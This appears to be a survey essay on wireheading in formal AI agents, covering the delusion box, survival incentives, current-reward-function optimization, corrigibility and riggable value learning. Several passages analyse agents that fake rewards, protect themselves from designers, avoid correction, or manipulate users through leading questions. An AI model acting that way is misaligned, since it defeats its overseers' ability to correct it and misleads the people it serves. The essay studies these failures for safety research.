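The prediction-seeker's goal is to predict its next observation correctly, but it keeps making mistakes about the real world. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight of hypotheses, so the number of mistakes it makes before identifying the true hypothesis is roughly the logarithm of that hypothesis's starting weight. If the shortest program for its world is 500 bits long, it will make about 500 mistakes. But to use a delusion box, the agent only needs to know that its world has one, not which world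 it is in. If all the worlds with a box together start with a weight of one in a thousand, about ten mistakes are enough to learn this. The agent then programs the box to produce something perfectly predictable, such as an endless string of zeros, and makes no more mistakes.

The reinforcement learner only has to alter one number, so it can still see the world as it is. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their observations, which blinds them to the world. Ring and Orseau compare this self-deception to human drug use and find the blinded agents closer to it, since the reinforcement learner can still reason and take in information.

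### The agent that keeps looking

The knowledge-seeker wants its history to rule out as many hypotheses as possible. Suppose that eight equally likely hypotheses still fit, and that they all include a delusion box but disagree about the inner environment. If the agent has the box show it a blank screen for three steps, all eight survive, because they all predict the blank screen. If it leaves the box alone and each real observation rules out half of the remaining hypotheses, only one survives after three steps. Ring and Orseau argue more generally that faking observations can never bring the total weight of the surviving hypotheses below the total weight of those that include a box. To get below that, the agent has to observe the inner environment, which the box would hide. They conclude that the agent will not "consistently" use the box, though it may still experiment to find out what the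 box does.

Yet the knowledge-seeker's goal, like the others, is about perceptions, since its utility depends only on its history. If someone else put it in a simulation full of new puzzles, it would be just as satisfied as in the real world. So a goal about perceptions does not by itself lead to self-delusion. The danger arises when the agent can produce high-utility perceptions for itself. An agent can easily write itself a reward of 1 or an image of a strawberry, but a knowledge-seeker learns nothing from a message it has just written to itself.

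Ring and Orseau conclude that their other agents care only about "some inner value" and not about the environment. For the goal-seeker, this conclusion depends on a utility function that uses its observations but not its actions. The program the agent sends to the box is part of its action, so a utility function of the whole history, including actions, could take the deception into account. The function u\* from the strawberry example does so through the robot's model of the world. Bill Hibbard's answer to the delusion box, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), also relies on such a model.

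The 2011 knowledge-seeker also has a weakness, which Orseau described in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by MIRI, an AI alignment research institute. He said that the agent works only in deterministic worlds. Where there is real randomness, it may mistake noise for information and stare forever at a television tuned to no channel. He thought one could well call this self-delusion. The agent doesn't falsify anything, but it is at least caught in a perceptual trap.

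Orseau and colleagues repaired the agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* by making it seek observations that it expects to change its beliefs, instead of observations that are merely hard to predict. The toss of a fair coin is hard to predict, but once you know that the coin is fair, another toss teaches you nothing. Aslanides compared the two designs in a maze where one tile gave out reward at random. Agents of the older type found the tile and tended to stay there, because nothing else in the maze could surprise them. In the more favourable of two tests, the repaired agent explored nearly 99 percent of the maze in 200 steps, while two versions of the older agent averaged 87 and 73 percent. However, in one comparison the older agents collected more reward than an agent trying to maximise reward, and Aslanides could not explain why.

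Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for a generally intelligent machine. I doubt this, except perhaps for a machine whose job is research. A knowledge-seeker's goal doesn't include getting the strawberry onto the pedestal, and it would cut the strawberry up if it could learn more that way.

### When the agent can die

In the setup so far, nothing can go wrong for an agent that uses the box. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau put the agent's own program in the inner environment, where other things can read and overwrite it. For comparison, they introduce a *survival agent*, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its program is still the original and 0 otherwise.

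Suppose the program can take only two forms, the original reinforcement learner or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output zero. As long as the reinforcement learner stays intact, it can use the box to get a reward of 1 at every step. Once something turns it into the simpleton, the reward is 0. The survival agent would receive the same numbers, so the two agents have the same best plan. Since the box supplies the reward, the only thing left for the reinforcement learner to influence is whether it continues to exist in its present form.

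Olds's most affected rats pressed the pedal until they were exhausted, but a reinforcement learner of the kind Ring and Orseau describe would take better care of itself. It can fake its reward while still watching the world for threats, and it has good reason to do so. The wireheading agent in Aslanides's maze was harmless, but nothing in the maze could switch it off. Ring and Orseau mention hiding, negotiating and "eliminating threats" as ways a goal-seeker might make itself safe before turning to the delusion box. The reinforcement learner would have the same motive to protect itself, and the people most likely to interfere with its program are its designers.

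The prediction-seeker is worse off, because it has to blind itself to use the box, and it can learn about dangers only by looking at the world and making mistakes. The knowledge-seeker also needs to stay intact, which makes it more cautious, but survival alone doesn't achieve its goal, so it still has to explore and learn.

A strong interest in survival can stop an agent from learning. Ring and Orseau describe a world that deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. After enough bad experiences, the agent never takes that action again, so it will not find out if the danger later disappears.

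The survival result also depends on the range of the rewards. Ring and Orseau's rewards run from 0 to 1, and losing one's program means getting 0, so the agent always has something to lose. In a small example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent can repeatedly choose either a reward of 1 in safety or a reward of 2 with an even chance each time that everything ends. Each later step counts half as much as the one before. Always playing safe is worth 1 in total, and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. But if rewards ran from −1 to 0 and death still counted as 0, even a perfect delusion box could offer nothing better than death, and the agent would have no reason to protect itself. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work on AIXI by Martin and colleagues, who found that agents with only negative rewards can be suicidal.

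### Proofs and assumptions

Ring and Orseau mostly present "statements" with "arguments", which they say are less rigorous than theorems with proofs. The two thresholds follow from the set-up by short derivations. The claim about the knowledge-seeker is looser, because it concerns an agent that already knows the true environment, and they simply expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They argue for the survival result only in the case with two possible programs, then suggest that it has a more general meaning.

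Orseau proved in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* that, for a class of horizons, the knowledge-seeker eventually explores as well as any agent could. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), this holds for both the older and the repaired design in all deterministic computable environments. These include a deterministic world with a delusion box, so the theorem supports extending the claim that the knowledge-seeker avoids the box from a fully informed agent to a learning one. For the fully informed agent, the claim still rests on Ring and Orseau's argument.

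This argument assumes that the agent has already explored its world and is confident enough that the box exists, as Ring and Orseau say in a footnote. A reward maximiser may never find the box, because AIXI explores only while it expects what it learns to increase its reward, and Genewein and colleagues note that it stops once it is certain enough. Aslanides gave a simplified AIXI a strong but false belief that the squares next to it were probably traps, where it would lose 5 points per step forever. It lost only 1 point per step by waiting, so it stayed in its corner for the whole run and never discovered its mistake. It would also have missed a delusion box two squares away. But an agent that never leaves its corner can't do useful work such as fetching strawberries, and an agent that does learn about its surroundings may well learn about its own sensors.

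The assumption of unlimited computing power seems less important to me. Ring and Orseau need it because only an uncomputable agent is certain to find the best strategy. A real agent could overlook a complicated way to tamper with its inputs. But Aslanides's agent ran in a web browser and still took its shortcut once the shortcut was within range. Using a simple shortcut takes little intelligence if the agent already knows what it does.

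AIXI's separation from the world is a more serious difficulty. All of its hypotheses are computable but AIXI is not, so it cannot consider a world that contains itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that it also cannot consider a world that contains another AIXI. This is a problem for a theory about agents that tamper with their own inputs and lose their own programs. Ring and Orseau's mortal agents are only partly in the world, because their code is in the inner environment but an infinitely fast computer outside it runs that code. Orseau and Ring's later *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) removes the outside computer and has the environment itself compute the agent, within limits of time and space.

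### Tomasik's reply

Tomasik (2014) suspects that wireheading may be uncommon, because most agents are either too simple to do it on purpose or clever enough to refuse. A robot that seeks light might end up pressed against a light bulb forever, but only by accident. A cleverer agent would refuse because it would see that, once it had faked its rewards, it would stop working for the things it now values. Tomasik explains people's refusal of Nozick's experience machine in the same way. The machine would satisfy the part of their goals that concerns their own happiness, but their children and friends would have to manage without them. He also notes that beliefs are hard to fake at will. For example, an animal fleeing a predator can't decide to believe that it is relaxing on a beach.

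Tomasik calls his argument speculative and mentions having heard of AIs that did wirehead themselves. One weakness of the argument is that it pairs simple goals with simple minds, but an agent can have one without the other. AIXI has an extremely simple goal, yet no agent is better at predicting the consequences of its actions.

Tomasik's explanation for the clever agent's refusal is also incomplete. He suggests that an agent will wirehead if it judges an action by the standard it will have afterwards, but not if it uses the standard it has beforehand. But Ring and Orseau's immortal reinforcement learner has the same utility function throughout. It judges the box by its present standard, which values a fake reward of 1 as much as a real one. Tomasik's clever agent refuses because its present values are about the outside world. I think he is right about agents like that, and about most parents,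 but his explanation doesn't cover an agent that values only its reward.

When Tomasik asked the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber whether AIs were likely to wirehead, Schmidhuber answered that the survivors would be the ones that didn't. That is plausible for agents that neglect everything else once they have their reward, as drug addicts sometimes do. It is much less plausible for Ring and Orseau's mortal reinforcement learner, which would use the delusion box and then devote all its intelligence to staying alive.

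## Does judging the future by present values prevent wireheading?

Tomasik's explanation of why a clever agent would refuse to wirehead also shows how to build an agent that refuses. If an agent fakes its success because it judges the future by the standard it will have then, its designers can make it use the standard it has now. This small change removes a whole class of shortcuts. But an agent that judges the future by its present standard also has a reason to stop its designers from correcting that standard.

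### Two ways to use an evaluator

In *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility*, JGWeissman (2010) imagines an agent with a function called CalculateUtility, which works out how good the universe is from what the agent currently knows. The agent has two options. Option A leads to a state worth 0 but leaves the agent falsely believing it is worth 10. Option B leads to a state worth 6, and the agent will know its value.

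If the agent chooses by what it expects CalculateUtility to return after each option, it picks A, because it expects 10 after A and 6 after B. If it instead runs CalculateUtility now on the outcomes it predicts, it gets 0 for A and 6 for B, so it picks B. The agent has the same function and knowledge in both cases, but in the first it tries to bring about a high output, while in the second it uses the function to compare futures. JGWeissman adds that a similar problem arises if the agent can rewrite CalculateUtility to return large values for things that would have happened anyway.

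Everitt and colleagues express the difference in symbols. At step k, a standard reinforcement learner maximises the expected value of

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

while an agent that judges by its present standard maximises the expected value of

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Both sums run over the future steps, from t = k + 1 to the last step, m. Sₜ is the environment state at step t, and R turns a state into a reward. Θ is the settings of the reward function, such as the +1 or −1 for each rock and diamond in the grid world with the adjustable tiles. Θₜ is the settings in force at step t, which the agent may have changed by then. Θₖ is the settings in force when the agent chooses, which it can no longer affect.

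Suppose diamonds currently count +1 and rocks −1, and the agent could flip a switch to make rocks count +1 before pushing two rocks and a diamond into the goal area. The standard agent values the result at 3 per step. The agent that uses its present settings values it at 1 − 2 = −1. It values a diamond alone at 1, so it doesn't flip the switch or push the rocks.

Everitt and colleagues call this method *current-RF optimization*, where RF stands for reward function. They trace it to Schmidhuber, who needed it in 2007 for his "Gödel machine", a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code.

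Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, tested the method in a grid world modelled on the puzzle game Baba Is You, where the player changes the rules by pushing words around. The user wanted diamonds, but there were more rocks. A standard agent soon learned to push the word that set the reward and then collect rocks. The current-RF agent left the word alone and collected diamonds. It earned less reward than the standard agent but did the task much better, so a designer who compared only their rewards would have chosen the wrong one. But the researchers had told the current-RF agent where to find its reward function and had trained separate estimates for rocks and diamonds, so it only had to look up which estimate to use. A real-world robot might first have to work out which parts of its surroundings make up its reward function.

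### When is it harmless for an agent to change itself?

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved more general results about agents that can rewrite themselves at any step. In their example, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. They compare three agents:

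- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
- An *ignorant* agent judges by its present utility function, but predicts its future actions as if changing itself would not affect them.
- A *realistic* agent judges by its present utility function and correctly predicts how its modified self would act.

Suppose the agent averages a utility of 0.6 per step when it plays properly. After the command, it would have no reason to prefer one move to another and would average 0.05 by the original utility function. Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so a constant utility of 1 is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total.

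| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of typing the command | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Types it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.5 | Plays on |

Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove a general version of each row. They conclude that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges them by its current utility function. A realistic agent may still rewrite its code to run faster, but every later version will act as well as the original would have, judged by the original utility function.

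Hibbard had already proved something similar in *Model-based Utility Functions*, for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict improvement. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that his proof shows only that *some* optimal policy leaves the agent's goal alone, which is true even of an ignorant agent. But the ignorant agent also has policies that it rates just as highly and that lead it to wreck its circuits.

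Everitt, Filan and colleagues call part of their result for realistic agents "nearly tautological", because they measure the agent's performance by the same utility function that it maximises. The result also assumes that the agent knows what every modification would do and chooses perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the result fails without perfect rationality. It considers agents that sometimes choose a worse action, have slightly wrong values, have an inaccurate model of the environment, or discount the future wrongly. When such agents can modify themselves, their performance may deteriorate exponentially, and an agent that began with the right values may gradually lose them. This is a serious limitation, because every real agent has some of these flaws, and an agent with poor judgement will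 use that judgement to design its successor.

### The cost of loyalty

Even a perfectly rational agent is a problem if its designers gave it the wrong utility function. In the world with the adjustable tiles, a visit to the user corrects a reward function that favours rocks. A current-RF agent that foresees the correction avoids the user and gathers rocks, because a future self with other values would do less to satisfy its present ones. The realistic chess player doesn't type the command for the same reason. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to protect its goals in this way.

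Some current-RF agents behave differently. Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents that take future changes of goal into account from agents that ignore them. An agent that ignores them plans each step as if it would make all its later choices by its present standard, so it sees no advantage in avoiding the user or stepping on the tiles. In the example, it passes the user in the course of its work, accepts the correction and gathers diamonds. It can look foolish, because it may push rocks into the goal area for a while and then take them out to make room for diamonds. But it does what the designers intended, unlike the agent that takes future changes into account.

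An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function might damage itself, but the same indifference lets people correct it. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between this agent and one that protects its reward function depends on whether it is more important to prevent accidental changes or to let the user make deliberate ones. The training method may influence which kind of agent results, even if no one intends it. They suggest that some versions of SARSA, a learning algorithm that accounts for what the agent will actually do later, may produce agents that protect their goals. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will make the best choices from then on, may produce agents that ignore such changes.

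An agent may also have a reason to *change* its goal, even when it judges by the present one. For instance, if others can inspect its reward function, it might adopt a friendlier one to convince them that it will cooperate. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tests for this incentive by capping the value of having the goal changed, as judged by the present goal, at the value of keeping it. If the cap alters which actions are best, the goal gives the agent an incentive to tamper. For example, if keeping its goal is worth 6 to an agent and adopting a more trusted goal is worth 8, the cap lowers the 8 to 6. The agent then no longer prefers to change its goal, so it fails the test.

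An agent is *corrigible* if it doesn't resist correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* also defines a stricter, recursive version, in which any agents that an agent's goal encourages it to build must also be corrigible. Without this requirement, an agent could accept every update itself but build helpers that refuse them.

### Learning what to value

An agent that has to find out what people want can't rely entirely on its present values, because it doesn't yet know what they should be. Suppose a drone has to deliver your sandwich but doesn't know whether you want it at home or at the office, and assigns each a probability of 1/2. Delivering to the right place earns 10 points, delivering to the wrong place earns 0, and asking you first subtracts 1 point.

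If the drone judges by its present mixture of values, a sandwich delivered to either place is worth 5. Your answer can't improve on that, so asking before delivering is worth 5 − 1 = 4, and the drone flies off without asking. If it judges by the values it will have after your answer, asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so it asks. The drone therefore has to care about its future evaluator to behave sensibly.

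Dewey's value learners, from *Learning What to Value*, do this by keeping a probability for each candidate utility function U and updating it on the history. The value they give to a history is

Σ P(U | history) × U(history)

where the sum runs over the candidates. The drone's values change when you answer, but its rule for learning from answers, P(U | history), stays the same. It applies this rule now to the histories it predicts, so in this respect it is still loyal to a present standard. It has nothing to gain by rewriting its future values directly, because the rule gives no credit for that.

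The drone may still gain by influencing the evidence. Suppose a sandwich delivered to the office always arrives cold and is worth at most 4. A neutral question is now worth (10 + 4)/2 − 1 = 6. But if the drone takes every answer at face value, and a leading question always gets the answer "home", the leading question is worth 10 − 1 = 9. Armstrong (2015) named this problem in *Motivated Value Selection* and set out conditions under which it arises. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Robust Delegation* (MIRI, 2018) compares a clever machine helping people to an adult trying to help a toddler. With the right questions, the adult could make the toddler seem to want almost anything.

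*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) calls a learning process *riggable* if the agent can push it in a chosen direction like this, and shows that the agent may even give up reward on *every* candidate function to do so. The drone does this. Flying straight home without asking leads to the same delivery as asking the leading question, and it earns 1 more reward whichever place you prefer, because asking reduces the reward. But the drone values flying straight home at only 5, because it would still be unsure what you wanted. It asks the leading question instead, to become certain of a convenient answer.

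### Reward as evidence

Reinforcement learners can also learn values, if they treat reward as information. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an agent that assumes there is some true utility function over states of the world and uses its rewards to infer that function. In the paper's chess example, a referee looks at the board and sends a reward, but the agent's sensors may have been tampered with, so the reward it receives may differ from the one the referee sent.

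Treating reward as evidence does not by itself remove the incentive to wirehead. Suppose the agent thinks losing is worth −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3, while a neutral position is worth 0 on either view. The agent can lose on purpose and set its sensor to read 1. Only the view that losing is good fits a lost game with a reward of 1, so the agent expects to become certain of that view. It therefore values this plan at 1 and prefers it to the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without a further constraint, such an agent gives every action the same value as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

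Their constraint makes the agent predict, for each state an action might lead to, both the reward its sensors will deliver and the reward the state deserves, based on the agent's beliefs about the true utility function. When the sensors are accurate, the two predictions should agree. In the lost game with the doctored sensor, the agent is certain that it will receive a 1 but thinks it only 1/3 likely that the state deserves a 1. The agent may take only actions for which the predictions match, so it may not take one that leads to this state.

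If an action passes the test, choosing it doesn't change the agent's *expected* beliefs about value, though the agent can still learn from the reward it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in the fridge for milk. Deciding to look shouldn't tell you whether there is any, but seeing it should. Doctoring the sensor is like deciding to look while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes. Under the constraint, losing is worth (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

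This method spares designers from listing every way of tampering or finding the part of the agent's model that represents its sensors. They must still provide a set of candidate utility functions, with probabilities that agree with the agent's reward predictions whenever the sensors are accurate. The constraint also doesn't rule out all tampering. In the neutral position, where the agent already expects a 0, it could fix its sensor at 0 and still satisfy the constraint, although it would gain nothing.

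Everitt and Hutter tried the method in a toy model with 20 states and 10 candidate functions. They could work out the right probabilities from two states they knew to be free of tampering. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state in which a doctored sensor gave the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, every state the constrained agent was permitted to choose had an undoctored sensor. Both agents took only one action and could go directly to any state. The experiment is therefore a check on the theorem rather than a test of a practical learning system. Everitt and Hutter left open the extension to longer sequences of actions.

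One utility function the agent might consider, which values reward itself, is especially awkward because it fits every reward the agent receives, whether from the referee or from a doctored sensor. Everitt and Hutter suggest that the agent may initially give this function too little probability for it to do any harm. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* is more pessimistic. When we send a large reward to show that we like something about the world, the agent may conclude that we liked the sending of the reward, and no observation can refute this. The agent's behaviour then depends on how likely it thought this idea was at the start, and its designers cannot count on experience to correct a bad initial estimate.

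### Learning that the agent cannot steer

A stronger safeguard is to make the learning process *uninfluenceable*. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* uses this term for a process in which background facts about the environment wholly determine what the agent learns. For the drone, the relevant fact is where you want your sandwich. If the drone knows that a leading question will get the answer "home" wherever you want the sandwich, it will learn nothing from the answer. The leading question is then worth only 5 − 1 = 4, so the drone asks a neutral one.

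Everitt and colleagues describe two such designs. In *direct learning*, the agent treats the reward function its users intended as fixed but unknown, and whatever they do or say as evidence about it. In the world with the adjustable tiles, this agent goes to the user as soon as it can, provided it knows the user is trustworthy. However, it never observes the intended function, so it cannot learn from experience how people's behaviour reflects their intentions. Its designers have to specify this, and if they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The agent can also go too far in seeking evidence, and Everitt and colleagues mention one that interrogates its user by force.

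The other design uses a *counterfactual* reward function. The agent works out what reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, and pursues that function. In the same grid world, the harmless policy might be to go to the user and stay there. The agent can predict that the user would then have set the function to reward diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. Stepping on the tiles now doesn't affect what would have happened under the harmless policy. This agent *can* learn from experience how users make corrections. But it may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy, such as one that responds to a mistake the agent has just made.

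Both designs can take a lot of computation, and both require designers to make many decisions in advance. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* warns that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Everitt and colleagues propose a compromise, an uninfluenceable learner that ignores possible changes to its own learning process. It would plan for what it might learn but have no reason to stop people from replacing the process with a fixed reward function if the learning went wrong.

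### Easy and hard wireheading

Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* divides wireheading into an "easy" and a "hard" problem. In the easy problem, the designers can build the evaluator they want and only have to stop the agent from attacking it. MIRI imagines an evaluator in a box that gives out rewards and even punishes attempts to tamper with it. If the agent's goal is a high output from the box, it will still look for a way to take control of it. If the agent instead evaluates its plans using the box as it is now, a plan to hack the box will get a low score. Current-RF optimization solves the easy problem this way.

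In the hard problem, nobody can build the right evaluator, because what the designers want depends on human values, which nobody can write down in full. The agent has to refer to people's values somehow, and people are part of the world it can change. *Robust Delegation* gives the example of a drug that makes people care about nothing except taking it. An agent whose goal is to satisfy people's preferences might hand out this drug, because the new preferences are so easy to satisfy. The agent would then be wireheading its users, as a hedonistic agent wireheads itself, even though it would not need to change its own code and all its observations could be accurate.

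An agent that satisfied the preferences people have today would still be judging the future by a present standard. This would have the same drawback, because people change their minds for good reasons as well as bad ones. Approval-directed agents avoid some of the difficulty by leaving a human to judge each action. According to *Stable Pointers to Value II*, this raises new questions about whether to trust the agent's model of human approval, and whether agents that don't plan ahead can compete with agents that do.

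Writers use the term "observation-utility" in more than one way. Everitt and colleagues describe Dewey's observation-utility maximiser as having a utility function over histories. Demski uses the term for an agent that judges its plans by its present utility function, whatever that function evaluates. MIRI notes that other writers count such agents as reinforcement learners. A paperclip maximiser that judges the future by its present values fits Demski's description but not Dewey's, because its utility function is over states of the world rather than histories.

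JGWeissman's agent chose option B because it used its present utility function to score the states of the universe it predicted. Judging the future by present values doesn't prevent wireheading if those values concern something other than the state of the universe. A strawberry robot that judges camera images by its present rule has no reason to rewrite the rule, but it can still hold up the picture. Everitt, Filan and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their theorem. Their realistic chess player won't set its own utility to 1, but it might alter the chess program to report victories it hasn't won. *Stable Pointers to Value II* observes that a robot that judges its bridge-building by camera images could similarly play its camera a video of a bridge going up. Doing so would be entirely consistent with the robot's present values.

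## Can a utility function over the agent's model of the world prevent self-deception?

We want the strawberry robot to judge the pedestal, not the camera image, but it knows about the pedestal only through the camera. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard proposes that the agent first infer from its history what its surroundings are probably like, and then judge those surroundings.

Hibbard introduces the idea with an example about his dogs. He can't see them as he writes, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, and because he can't hear them he believes they are resting. He concludes that they are reasonably happy, which is one of the things he wants. His evidence came through his senses, but he evaluates his mental model of the dogs. If he watches a film that evening, he will use what he sees and hears to update his model of a make-believe world, not his model of the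 real one.

### Two steps

The agent starts by looking for a model, which is a program that could have produced its observations in response to its actions. The program may include random events, and it may keep track of hidden variables that never appear in the observations. The agent picks the program q with the largest value of

P(h | q) × ρ(q)

Here h is the history, P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce it, and ρ(q) is the same starting weight that AIXI gives to a program. A good model therefore fits the history and is short.

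Even with a good model, the agent may know how its surroundings work without knowing what state they are in. Let z be one possible history of the hidden variables, and let u(h, z) be the utility of the agent's history if z is what really happened. The utility of the history is then

u(h) = Σ P(z | h) × u(h, z)

where the sum runs over every possible z, and the agent uses its model to calculate the probabilities. For the strawberry robot there are two possibilities, a strawberry on the pedestal or none, worth 1 and 0. So u(h) is the probability that the strawberry is there, given everything the robot has seen and done. This is the function u\* from the first strawberry example.

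Researchers currently use formulas of this kind. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes agents that follow a "reward machine", a chart of a task's stages with rewards for moving between them. When the agent can't be sure which stage it has reached, it weights the reward for each possible move by the probability of that move.

The second step matters more than the first because an agent can use a detailed model of the world to plan and still value only its reward signal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers an agent that plans entirely in terms of its beliefs about hidden states. If this agent can fix all its future rewards at a number higher than any genuine reward, it does so, whatever it believes about the world.

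### Why a fake observation doesn't help

Holding a picture of a strawberry up to the camera does not change u(h), because the robot knows from its history that the camera would now show a strawberry whether or not one is there.

An honest look doesn't raise the robot's expected score by itself either. Suppose the robot has tried to place a strawberry on a pedestal and assigns a probability of 0.9 to its being there. If it looks, the probability will rise to 1 nine times in ten and fall to 0 one time in ten, so the average is still 0.9. But if the robot sees an empty pedestal, it can fetch another strawberry, a chance it would miss with its lens covered. If the second attempt also works nine times in ten, looking raises the expected score to 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.99.

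A model-based agent has two reasons to leave the delusion box alone. It gains nothing from a false observation, and it may lose information it could have used. Hibbard's examples mainly illustrate the second reason.

### Hibbard's examples

The first example has three variables, s, r and v, each on or off. The agent normally sees s and v but never r. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is on if exactly one of r and v was on, and off otherwise, but with probability 0.01 this result is reversed. The agent can replace both of its observations with values it chooses, which amounts to a simple delusion box. It scores 1 whenever it guesses r correctly.

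The agent has to learn all of this during a long training period, when its utility function rewards it only for learning how its surroundings work. The two observations mostly repeat a cycle of seven steps, which two on-off variables could not produce alone because they have only four combinations. If the agent uses the box for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually resumes where it would have been without the interruption. Some unobserved state must therefore have kept going through the cycle, and the shortest explanation has three hidden variables. Hibbard searched 1,458 simple alternatives by computer, and only the true rule reproduced the cycle. The agent could still learn a false rule if the random glitches happened to coincide with one of its own actions, but this becomes very improbable as the training gets longer.

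After training, the agent starts to score by guessing r. It can track r as long as it keeps looking. If it leaves the box on, it misses the glitches as they accumulate, and its accuracy falls towards 0.5. Hibbard's book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* gives the agent's accuracy as 0.99 when it keeps looking. By his equations it should be 1, because r is the value of s that the agent saw one step earlier, but this correction strengthens his conclusion.

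In the second example, a hidden variable takes a new random value every four steps, and the agent scores by predicting it. An agent that keeps looking is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. With the box always on, it averages 0.5. Hibbard concludes that this agent won't deceive itself either. But the agent has a reason to look only once after each change. It could leave the box on for the other three steps and still average 0.875.

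### A hidden switch

In a simpler case, we can calculate what the agent loses by not looking. A switch behind a panel is on or off, and at each step it flips with probability 0.01. The agent can set a dial to "on" or "off", and it scores 1 for every step on which the dial matches the switch. It can look at the switch through a camera, or it can use a delusion box that makes the camera show a match every time.

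Let pₙ be the probability that the agent's best guess is right n steps after its last look. The guess will be right at the next step if it is right now and the switch stays put, or if it is wrong now and the switch flips:

pₙ₊₁ = 0.99 × pₙ + 0.01 × (1 − pₙ) = 0.01 + 0.98 × pₙ

Subtracting 1/2 from both sides gives

pₙ₊₁ − 1/2 = 0.98 × (pₙ − 1/2)

so the agent's advantage over a coin toss shrinks by 2 percent at each step. At the moment of looking the agent is certain, so p₀ = 1 and

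pₙ = (1 + 0.98ⁿ) / 2

This is 0.99 after one step, 0.91 after 10, 0.68 after 50 and 0.51 after 200. An agent that looks at every step is right 99 percent of the time.

Now compare this agent with one that scores by the camera image, over 50 steps:

| What the agent scores by | Expected score if it looks at every step | Expected score if it uses the box throughout |
|---|---|---|
| The switch, as its model represents it | 49.5 | 40.6 |
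| The camera image | 49.5 | 50 |

The second agent gains half a point by using the box, and the first loses almost nine.

If the switch never flips, or flips on a schedule the model-based agent has learned, the agent needs to look only once. It then scores 50 with or without the box, so it has no reason to prefer either option. Hibbard acknowledges this and answers in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that our universe is random, so no agent will ever predict it perfectly.

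That is a reasonable answer, but randomness somewhere in the universe isn't enough. The agent must be uncertain about something that affects its score, and looking must gain it more points than it loses. Suppose each look at the original switch takes away 0.1 points. The agent then does best by looking every fifth step, which averages about 0.95 points per step, compared with 0.89 if it looks constantly. This is sensible, and an agent that looks away because it already knows the answer isn't deceiving itself. Even in the deterministic case, a model-based agent has no reason to seek out the box. But a small advantage, such as saving the camera's battery, would be enough to make it leave the box on and miss anything its model had failed to predict.

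### When the sensor is part of the world

Hibbard admits that he argues from examples and has no proof for a broad class of agents. Everitt and Hutter give a general version of his argument. They divide the state of the world into the state of the agent's sensor and an "inner state" that contains everything else, such as the position on a chessboard. If the utility function depends only on the inner state, then the value of an action depends only on which inner states it is likely to bring about, so the agent gains nothing by falsifying the sensor. The proof takes only three lines because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption about the utility function.

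Without this assumption the conclusion can fail. A sensor is a physical object, so a utility function over states of the world can refer to it. Everitt and Hutter give this example:

u(state) = d(u′(state))

Here u′ is the correct reward for the state, and d is how the sensor changes that reward before reporting it. A chess-playing agent with this utility function could lose its game and still get a utility of 1 by rigging the sensor so that d always returns 1. The agent's model would correctly represent both the lost game and the rigged sensor, but the agent values a sensor that reads 1.

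Formally, this agent's goal concerns a state of the world, just as the goal of putting a strawberry on a pedestal does. We can call it world-directed or perception-bound, depending on whether we count the sensor as part of the environment or the agent. Specifying a goal over states of the world therefore doesn't by itself rule out wireheading.

Everitt and Hutter report in a footnote that Hibbard, in private communication, argued that his model-based utility functions are "different in spirit" from functions of the inner state. They respond that a similar argument against wireheading seems to apply to both. Hibbard's examples suggest what he may have had in mind. In the second, the utility function refers to "the environment variable that is observed". The agent has experimented with the box and learned that this variable can differ from the reading, so the phrase refers to the variable and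 not the reading. That specification deals with the problem in his examples, but his formula would work just as well with one that referred to the reading.

Everitt and Hutter also suggest a partial remedy, which is to limit how much the sensor's state can affect the utility. If it can change the utility by at most a small amount ε, tampering with the sensor can change a plan's value by at most ε. One way to set such a limit is to score every small patch of the world by the same rule and add up the scores, since a sensor takes up only a few patches. This might suit a designer who wants people to be happy wherever they live, provided that the agent's model is laid out roughly as the world is. It would not help the strawberry robot, whose goal concerns only one pedestal.

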